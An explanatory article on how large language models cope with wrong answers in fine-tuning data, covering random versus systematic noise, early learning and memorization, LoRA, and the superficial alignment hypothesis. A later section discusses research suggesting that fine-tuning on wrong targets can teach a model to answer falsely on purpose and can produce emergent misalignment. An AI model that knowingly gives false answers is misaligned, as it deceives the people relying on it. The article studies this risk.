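# How robust large language models are to errors in fine-tuning data, and what pre-training contributes

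## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the kinds of error

Robustness to errors in fine-tuning data is the degree to which a large language model still performs well after learning from example answers, some of which are wrong. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers build them in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from very large amounts of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, the shorter stages that follow, it learns from examples how to answer questions and carry out instructions. The examples come from paid annotators, web forums and, increasingly, other models, all of which produce some wrong answers. Checking every answer is expensive, so developers need to know which mistakes do harm and how much. A common view is that they do rather little, because the model has already acquired its knowledge in pre-training.

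### The two stages of training

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that this simple task teaches a model so much because predicting words requires knowledge of what the text is about. Predicting the last word of a sentence about the square root of 4 requires a little arithmetic, and completing a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. Nobody has to label the data, since the text already contains the correct next word.

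Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if the prompt were the start of a list.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. Developers pair each prompt with an example answer, called the target, and train the model to reproduce it. After SFT, the model answers the prompt about France with a sentence that names Paris. Other training stages often follow, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that score well. The RLHF Book notes that these later stages can repair some of the damage from noisy SFT data.

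Pre-training uses far more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, had 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and 330 billion of SFT, a ratio of about 46 to 1. The gap is wider for the small model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which had 2.8 trillion tokens of pre-training and fewer than 100,000 SFT examples, selected from more than ten million. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists far more SFT examples, 22.2 million.

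The stages overlap more than these figures suggest. The pre-training data of *K2-Horizon* already include material in the style of SFT examples, and a quarter of the SFT tokens in *Jais 3* repeat data from an earlier stage to preserve the model's existing abilities. At least for recent models, the knowledge credited to "pre-training" therefore comes from a mixture of pre-training and fine-tuning material.

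### What fine-tuning minimizes

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower a quantity known as the loss. For a prompt x and a target y that consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the target's tokens, each given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) averages this sum over the examples, while Jurafsky and Martin divide it by the number of tokens. The choice affects how much a long target counts relative to a short one. Developers use the same formula in pre-training, but in SFT they usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. A spelling mistake in a prompt may then confuse the model, but SFT does not train the model to produce it.

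Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If the target is "Charles Darwin", and the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5 and then "Darwin" 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If the target is "Herman Melville", and the model gives the two words 0.01 and 0.9, the loss is 4.61 + 0.11 = 4.72. Training on the second target lowers its loss by making "Herman Melville" more probable. The formula has no term for whether a target is true, and a target that the model gives a lower probability produces a larger loss and, as a rule, a larger correction to the weights.

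### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the well-known paper *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and obtained a capable assistant. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question as if it were part of an exam paper, a forum quarrel or an encyclopedia entry. On this hypothesis, the later training selects the style of a helpful assistant and leaves the model's knowledge roughly unchanged.

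Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so its supporters and critics argue about different claims. They define a task's complexity at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The hypothesis then becomes that many complex tasks need only a short program if it can use a pre-trained model's weights.

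The hypothesis seems to imply that a model can tolerate wrong targets. If the model learns only format from a target, then it learns the same thing from "The capital of France is Lyon" as from the correct sentence, which is to answer briefly, in a full sentence, and stop. It would still take the fact from pre-training. Something similar happens with examples in a prompt, which do not change the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin report that such examples can improve a model's answers even when the examples are wrong, apparently because they mainly show the task and the form of the output.

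Zhou and colleagues inferred that a few fine-tuning examples suffice, and they took great care over the quality of those examples. They did not infer that wrong examples are harmless, which would require the further assumption that the model learns the format of a target but not its content. The training loss does not separate the two, since it counts the wrong answer "Lyon" in the same way as the words "The capital of France is".

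### Kinds of error

The literature tends to put all wrong targets under the heading of "noise", which hides large differences in what they contribute to training.

A random error is a wrong target that follows no pattern. For a question-answering task, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the correct answer with one from a random other question, so a question about an author might receive a river, a date or a football club. Because such answers differ from one another and follow no rule, a model can reproduce them only by memorizing individual examples. The correct answer can therefore remain the most likely one at a surprisingly high error rate (the share of training examples with a wrong target).

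The effect of errors depends partly on how many wrong answers are available. For a task with only two labels, positive and negative reviews, the same experiments introduce errors by flipping the labels of randomly chosen reviews. Every mislabelled positive review is therefore labelled negative, so the errors cannot spread across several wrong labels and cancel out.

Systematic errors follow a consistent pattern, which a model can learn as a rule. For example, if every target in a set of geography questions gives the country's largest city as its capital, the targets are right for France and wrong for Australia, Turkey and Brazil. The model can learn to name the largest city without memorizing individual answers, and may then apply that rule to countries that never appeared in the data. Neither more data with the same error nor a lower loss will help. Human annotators' mistakes often fall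 between random and systematic because they cluster on ambiguous or difficult cases, a pattern researchers call instance-dependent noise.

Longer targets add a further complication because many contain a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the written intermediate steps before a final answer. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) uses an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those pupils have black hair, and six pupils have both. How large is the class? The correct trace is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18.

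One way to corrupt this trace is to write 13 at the end of the first line and leave the second line unchanged, so that it still starts from 12 and ends at 18. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, call this static noise because they add it after the computation is complete. The error affects a token or two, and everything after it still fits the question. They suggest that models tolerate such errors because they can predict a later step from several earlier steps, most of them correct, without depending on the wrong one.

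An error does more harm when later steps carry it forward. Havrilla and Iyer use the term dynamic noise for errors that enter during the computation. In a version of the class problem by Misra and colleagues, an 8 replaces the 6, and the trace becomes 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24, which is given as the final answer. The arithmetic is correct in both steps, but the question contains no 8, so the answer is wrong. Using a number that isn't in the question is one of six types of mistake that Misra and colleagues identified by reading a small model's failed solutions. The others are a miscalculation, a wrong operation, a valid number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step and a missing step.

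A trace and its final answer can also be wrong independently of each other. Misra and colleagues build examples in which a faulty trace ends in the correct answer without justifying it, and others in which a sound trace ends in a wrong answer. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the faulty traces and discard the sound ones. An error rate alone also doesn't show how much of each trace is wrong. A rate of 100% may mean one wrong digit in every trace or traces that are wrong from beginning to end, so Havrilla and Iyer report the share of affected examples and the amount of noise within each example separately.

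The last kind is a target that is true but that the base model doesn't know, so it isn't an error in the ordinary sense. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) study such targets in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the base model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the correct answer is Hubbard County. They classify a fact as unknown if the model never gives the correct answer across ten different prompts, checking its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt.

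Such a target resembles a falsehood in its effect on the loss, because the model gives both a low probability. The worry, which predates their study, is that along with the fact the model learns to guess, that is, to state specific things for which it has no basis. Comparing the dataset with an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem, because it depends on the particular model as well as the target.

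### Robust compared with what

Claims of robustness need a baseline, and researchers use two. They compare a model fine-tuned on faulty data either with the same model fine-tuned on clean data instead, or with the model before any fine-tuning.

| Share of correct answers | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 30% | 80% | 60% |
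| Task B | 70% | 74% | 68% |

On task A, errors in the fine-tuning data lower the score by 20 points compared with clean data, so the model looks fragile. But it still scores twice as high as before fine-tuning, so the faulty data were well worth using. On task B, the errors lower the score by only 6 points, which an author might describe as robust. But clean fine-tuning adds only 4 points on this task, so the model trained on faulty data ends up 2 points below its score before fine-tuning. Because there was so little gain to lose, the small drop is also weak evidence of resistance to errors.

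The comparison with clean data shows how much the errors reduce performance, and the comparison with the base model shows whether fine-tuning on the faulty data is better than not fine-tuning at all. Neither comparison is enough on its own. Scores before fine-tuning can be misleadingly low, because a base model may not answer in the form the test expects. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the small model GPT-2 classifies 0.12% of reviews correctly before fine-tuning, on a task where random guessing would achieve 50%. The model most likely hardly ever produced either label, so almost any fine-tuning would look like a large improvement. Some studies add a different kind of comparison. Chandra and colleagues compare model-written solutions that end in wrong answers with correct solutions by humans, which tests the origin of the data as well as their correctness.

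The fine-tuning method also affects the results. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which typically amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters according to Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Training only these matrices may leave the model less capacity to memorize individual wrong targets.

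The other choice is how to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. If the model gives the correct token of a one-token answer a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding is always right, while sampling without a temperature adjustment is wrong 40% of the time. With sampling, measured accuracy also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Misra and colleagues report 21.99% accuracy for their base model with one attempt per problem, but their main results count a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so the figures are not directly comparable.

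## What theory predicts when some targets are wrong

The simplest theory of wrong targets leaves out pre-training. It treats training examples as votes, and its prediction depends on whether the right answer still gets more votes than any other.

### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose many annotators answer the same multiple-choice question and a model trains on all their answers. Let q be the share of annotators who choose a given answer, and p the probability the model assigns to it. The average loss is −Σ q log p, summed over the possible answers, and it is lowest when p equals q for every answer. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the model therefore reproduces the proportions in its training data, including the proportion of wrong answers.

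Now let K be the number of possible answers and e the error rate. If the wrong targets spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 − e and each wrong answer e/(K − 1). Greedy decoding picks the right answer as long as

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which simplifies to e < (K − 1)/K

With four options and an error rate of 60%, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.2, so greedy decoding is still always right even though most of the targets are wrong. This holds until the error rate reaches a limit of 75% for four options, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, show that the change at this limit is abrupt. Just below it, the best answer to every question is the same as with clean data, but at the limit the data no longer favour the right answer to any question.

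None of this depends on pre-training. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain deep networks, given enough data, reach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below the limit. Their proof does not rely on earlier training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and it still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. If the random labels cover the ten digits evenly, ten of every 100 are right by chance, so the right label appears 11 times for every 10 appearances of each wrong label. A lead this small is reliable only in a large sample, which fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that more noise requires more data. The limit for ten options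 also fits a result from Havrilla and Iyer, whose model learned addition from traces with 70% of the digits corrupted but failed at 90%.

### When the errors agree

The result changes if the wrong targets are all the same, for example if every error in the four-option example falls on the same wrong answer.

| Wrong targets (60% of the data) | Probability of the right answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
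|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Always right | Right 40% of the time |
| All on one answer | 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0 | Always wrong | Right 40% of the time |

The limit is 50% when all the errors fall on one wrong answer, however many options the question has. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, show that if the errors spread over s wrong answers, the limit is s/(s + 1). An open-ended question has countless possible wrong answers, but this raises the limit only if the errors scatter over many of them, and errors that come from a popular misconception do not.

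Errors can change the best answer even more easily when a question is ambiguous. Suppose that careful readers would label a mixed review neutral 50% of the time, negative 40% and positive 10%. If one in five of the neutral labels becomes negative, only 10% of all labels change, but negative now leads by 50% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that evenly spread errors are the only kind that preserve the best answer in every such case. If each question has one certain answer, uneven errors do no harm with unlimited data, as long as the right answer remains the most common target.

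The limit also applies to each kind of question separately. A dataset with an error rate of 10% can contain one topic on which nearly every target is wrong, and correct targets on other topics do not offset those errors. In simulations by Oyen and colleagues, error rates of 10% and 20% significantly reduced accuracy when the errors fell on the clearest examples of each class and changed their labels to the most plausible wrong class. Human errors may be less damaging than this worst case. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in which 40% of the labels from human annotators were wrong, and estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of the images.

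### Outperforming the people who wrote the data

Sampling reproduces errors as often as the annotators made them, while greedy decoding keeps them out of the output even though the model has learned them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. If several experts answer the same questions equally often, a model that imitates them perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1 never does better than the best expert. At a low temperature it can do better, because its answers are then close to a majority vote among the experts.

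A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the evenly spread errors above, the model samples the right answer 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 84% of the time at 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model only on records of human chess games. When they limited the records to players rated up to 1,000, the model played at a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' moves varied less, so there were fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. Mistakes cancelling out in a similar way may partly explain weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model outperforms the weaker model that labelled its data.

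Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They made up facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly under greedy decoding, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% when sampled at a temperature of 1. GPT-2 could not have met these facts in pre-training, so its resistance to the errors must have come from the vote among the experts. The number of experts mattered because a single expert repeats the same false belief, whereas 100 experts hold different ones.

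Real experts often share misconceptions, and voting does not correct shared errors. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers then write most of the examples about law, so other people's common misconceptions about it appear less often.

### Early learning and memorization

The averaging result assumes unlimited data, but a fine-tuning set often contains each question only once. If a question's only target is wrong, there are no correct targets to outweigh it, and a model that fits every target exactly will get that question wrong, whatever the overall error rate. The model can still answer new questions correctly if it has learned a pattern that the correct examples share. Much therefore depends on whether it learns this pattern before it fits the wrong targets.

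In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier after randomly changing 40% of the labels. At first the classifier predicted the true label even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it memorized the wrong labels. They proved that the same two phases, early learning and then memorization, occur in a simple linear classifier, so the phases are not peculiar to deep networks.

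In their explanation, an example changes the weights more when the gap between its target and the model's current prediction is larger. A model might be trained on 100 four-option questions, ten of which have wrong targets. Before training, it gives every option a probability of 0.25, so the gap is 0.75 for each target. The combined gap is 67.5 for the 90 correct examples and 7.5 for the ten wrong ones. Correct examples also tend to change the weights in a shared direction, while random errors partly cancel. If the model then learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.95 on every question, the combined gap falls to 4.5 for the correct examples and rises to about 9.8 for the wrong ones. From this point on, the wrong examples affect the weights more, and with further training the model mostly memorizes them.

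In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) observed both phases in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained a model from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong sums. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for almost all of the wrongly labelled problems, although it had seen only wrong sums for them. After 5,000 steps, it began to reproduce the wrong sums. By the end, it had memorized nearly all of them and still solved new problems almost perfectly. On the memorized problems, the researchers could decode the correct sum from one intermediate layer about half the time, before the final layer replaced it with the wrong one. Memorization had added exceptions to the rule without erasing it. The researchers acknowledge that performance on new problems eventually collapses at higher error rates.

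Early learning has known exceptions. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number as hours do on a clock. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones from the start. Liu and Lu used the whole dataset for every update, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses small batches, so the result may not carry over. Finite training can also fall far short of the averaging result. With 113 possible answers, that result puts the limit on the error rate above 99%, but memorized errors badly distorted these networks' answers at an error rate of 80%. The networks had still learned the rule, as accuracy on new problems was almost perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant periodic component of each neuron's weights.

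Pre-trained models can also fall short. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Qwen2 reached only 57.7% accuracy with 40% of two-way labels flipped, even though that share is below the 50% limit.

### Training time and capacity

If memorization comes late, stopping early should reduce the harm. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, estimates when it begins during fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Up to a constant, the time is

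t* = log(1/e) / (γσ)

where γ is the learning rate and σ the strength of the weakest shared pattern that the added matrices can learn. Doubling the learning rate halves the time. Raising the error rate from 10% to 40% makes memorization begin about 2.5 times sooner. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear near its starting point, so it is a guide to what matters rather than a way to choose the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

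Steele also argues that LoRA has too little capacity to memorize many errors. The size of LoRA's added matrices depends on a setting called the rank, r. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the update has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is about 65,000, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. If there are more examples than degrees of freedom, the update cannot fit some sets of labels. But this bound applies to a single matrix and arbitrary labels, and a large model has hundreds of matrices, so the bound does not guarantee that LoRA will fail to memorize the errors in a typical fine-tuning set. In Steele's experiments, higher ranks did memorize errors sooner. The formula for t* does not readily explain this, because a higher rank admits weaker patterns, which lowers σ and should delay memorization.

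Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on BERT, an early pre-trained language model, using banking questions with 77 possible categories. They made 60% of the labels wrong at random. Full fine-tuning peaked at 78.2% accuracy but averaged only 58.5% over the last few epochs, while LoRA peaked at 81.9% and averaged 77.5%. Both reached about 93% with clean data. LoRA's smaller drop suggests that it memorized less, but Kim and colleagues found that it also learned the correct examples less well when errors were present.

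LoRA gave less protection against errors that favoured particular wrong categories. At an error rate of only 40%, its peak accuracy was 64.5%, slightly below full fine-tuning's 66.9%. Learning a consistent error takes little capacity, unlike learning many unrelated exceptions.

### What pre-training adds

Pre-training can help by making the correct pattern easier to learn. Zhu and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. A large network trained entirely on these labels lost accuracy as the error rate rose. A linear classifier on raw pixels was robust to the errors but never accurate. A linear classifier on features from a pre-trained network was both robust and accurate. In this comparison, the robustness came from the classifier's simplicity, and the pre-trained features allowed it to be accurate.

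Pre-training also gives a model a prior, which is a starting preference for some answers over others. To see how much this prior can matter, suppose a model knows the answers to a set of four-option questions and has two possible policies, "answer truthfully" and "answer falsely". It departs from either policy 5% of the time, so it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.05 under the truthful policy and 0.95 under the false one. Each training example with a wrong answer therefore favours the false policy by 19 to 1, and each one with a right answer favours the truthful policy by the same ratio.

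If pre-training favours the truthful policy by 1,000 to 1, and each wrong example shifts the odds towards the false policy by a factor of 19, the truthful policy still leads by about 3 to 1 after two wrong examples and no right ones. After three, the false policy leads by about 7 to 1. A much stronger prior delays the change only a little. With initial odds of a million to one, five wrong examples are enough. If only 25% of the examples are wrong, however, each wrong one comes with three right ones on average. Every such group of four shifts the odds towards the truthful policy by a factor of 361, so more data of this kind strengthens its lead.

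Real training does not follow these rules exactly, and nobody should expect three examples to make a chatbot give false answers. The toy model also leaves out other policies. At an error rate of 60%, its false policy would eventually prevail, even though the averaging result shows that greedy decoding stays right when errors are evenly spread. A third policy, which answers correctly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses among the wrong answers, would fit those data better than either of the two. Its most likely answer would still be right, but no such intermediate policy is available when the data are consistently wrong.

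### From the superficial alignment hypothesis to robustness

Written out in full, the inference from the superficial alignment hypothesis to robustness runs as follows:

1. A model acquires its knowledge almost entirely in pre-training.
2. Fine-tuning selects among behaviours that the model already has and leaves its knowledge in place.
3. A wrong target selects the same behaviour as a right target in the same format.
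4. A model fine-tuned on wrong targets will therefore still give right answers, in the format it has learned.

The hypothesis supplies the first two premises but not the third. Pre-training text contains lies, satire, wrong exam answers and confident mistakes as well as encyclopedia entries. A model that has learned to predict all of it can already continue a text by an unreliable author. If fine-tuning selects among existing behaviours, it can select giving false answers without removing any knowledge.

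In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its pre-training text, and later training adjusts which kind of character answers as the assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a related "inference" account, in which bad examples serve as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. That could affect answers on subjects the examples never mention.

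If fine-tuning on wrong targets makes a model lose its knowledge, the model should score about 25% on a four-option test, the result of guessing. If the model instead keeps its knowledge but learns to answer falsely, it should score well below 25%, because it has to recognize the right answer to avoid it so consistently.

Greater knowledge could even make a model more sensitive to wrong targets. In the toy example, a wrong target favours the false policy only because the model knows the right answer. If it didn't know which of the four options was right, both policies would give each option the same probability, and the target would favour neither. The model might still learn a false fact from the target, but this would not shift it towards falsehood in general. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finds that training a model against its own beliefs, by contrast, can induce misalignment.

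Early learning supports a more limited inference. Right and wrong targets share the same format, so a model may learn the format well before it memorizes scattered errors. Brief fine-tuning on such data could leave the model with the desired style and most of its accuracy. But a consistent falsehood is also a shared pattern, and the model may learn it just as early as the format.

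## How much fine-tuning adds to a pre-trained model

The argument that the superficial alignment hypothesis implies robustness depends on the premise that fine-tuning selects among behaviours a model already has. The best support for this comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 in which researchers made base models behave like assistants with very little training or none. They mostly judged whether the answers were helpful and well written. When researchers scored mathematics and factual accuracy instead, they found that fine-tuning contributed more.

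### Assistants from a thousand examples

For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their 1,000 fine-tuning examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or lightly edited the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of five other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objects that this figure adds ties to wins. The separate figures are less flattering:

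| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative test of the hypothesis. LIMA and Alpaca started from the same 65-billion-parameter base model, and Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, yet LIMA won twice as often as it lost. The other systems had different base models, so comparisons with them mix the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning.

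The post also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks and for testing only their own model on sensitive prompts. The model responded safely to 24 of the 30 prompts. One commenter replied that human judgments may be more reliable than benchmarks, some of which contain faulty questions, and that GPT-4 was the best model then available. However, workers who prefer one answer to another may not have checked that it is true.

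In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations of more than one exchange to the original 1,000 examples, which had contained none. The share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to converse in pre-training and that a little fine-tuning was enough to bring out the ability.

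### Prompting instead of training

If fine-tuning only selects a style, a good prompt might achieve the same result without changing any weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its fine-tuned version (4.74 to 4.67), but that of the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 to 4.47).

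In one case, fine-tuning seems to have made a model lose a fact. When the researchers asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the prompted base version of Mistral-7B correctly gave the new name, but the fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer so far at every position. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was the one the base model ranked most probable, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The tokens on which the models differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of disclaimers.

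These percentages are easy to overinterpret, because the base model was given everything the chat model had already written, including a sensible start to the answer. A few tokens can also matter far more than the rest. For example, "The capital of France is Lyon" differs from the correct sentence in only one word. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time and still lack a simple way to find the other 5%.

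Prompting did less well on a more established test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, which scores answers to a question and a follow-up question from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models, prompted using Lin and colleagues' method, with the developers' fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs, by 8.74 to 6.40 for Llama-3-70B. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, for which the prompt contained no examples. On the opening questions, prompting still scored higher for two models, both featured in Lin and colleagues' original work.

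Official fine-tuned models benefit from far more data and usually from reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost equally on opening questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* also supports the premise. It reports that base models can produce answers about as similar to an aligned model's as aligned models' answers are to one another. However, the prompts included hints about what the answer should contain, so the base model did not supply all of the content itself.

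### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues removed the questions from the LIMA data and fine-tuned models on the answers alone. An automated judge compared these models with ones fine-tuned on complete question-answer pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone, and only 2.4% before any fine-tuning. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is useful because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pre-training.

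Training on answers alone does not show a model which answer belongs to which question, so the models must have learned that in pre-training. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probabilities a model gave to an instruction's real answer and to a good answer to some other instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the real answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version, at 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it gave the matching answers too low a probability to produce them.

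Fine-tuning on answers unsuited to general instructions often still helped the model follow them. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons on general instructions after training only on solutions to school mathematics problems, and 22.9% after training only on poems. Neither version answered every request with a sum or a poem, but a version trained on chess games replied to almost everything with chess moves. Without fine-tuning, the model won 24.4% when three handwritten rules made it gradually more likely to stop, made it less likely to repeat tokens and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

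The judge in these experiments rated the overall quality of answers, which only loosely indicates whether they are true. One of the narrowly trained models generated a fluent, orderly account of how US states got their names, but it attributed Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent, when the name comes from a Native American language.

### Style saturates early, accuracy does not

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy and style separately. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several facts. They then used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes in wrong answers to the mathematics and multi-fact questions. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the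 number of examples grew into the thousands.

Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to the results for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Pre-training still mattered a great deal in these experiments. Base models that were better at a task stayed ahead after fine-tuning, and larger models gained more from additional examples.

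The same researchers showed that a test of style can hide a lack of accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%. On the multi-fact questions, however, the judge preferred the more accurate copy.

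Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated style from the rest inside the model. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its final layer, a single matrix, turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only this layer of a base model to imitate the chat version's predictions. This can make some tokens more likely, but it cannot change how the model processes the question.

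| Llama-2 model | GSM8K (correct) | TruthfulQA (true and informative) | Toxicity score | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| 7B, base with new final layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B, chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 4.34 |
| 13B, base with new final layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B, chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

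The new layer was enough to remove toxic and harmful answers in these tests. It also recovered more than half of the improvement in mathematics, apparently because it led the model to write out its working step by step. But on GSM8K the smaller model remained nine points behind its chat version, and the larger one about ten. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the larger model was 16 points behind.

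In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the base model with the new layer answered in nearly the same style as the chat model but got the total wrong. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. Both models worked out these amounts correctly, but the one with the new layer gave the total as $894 instead of $694.

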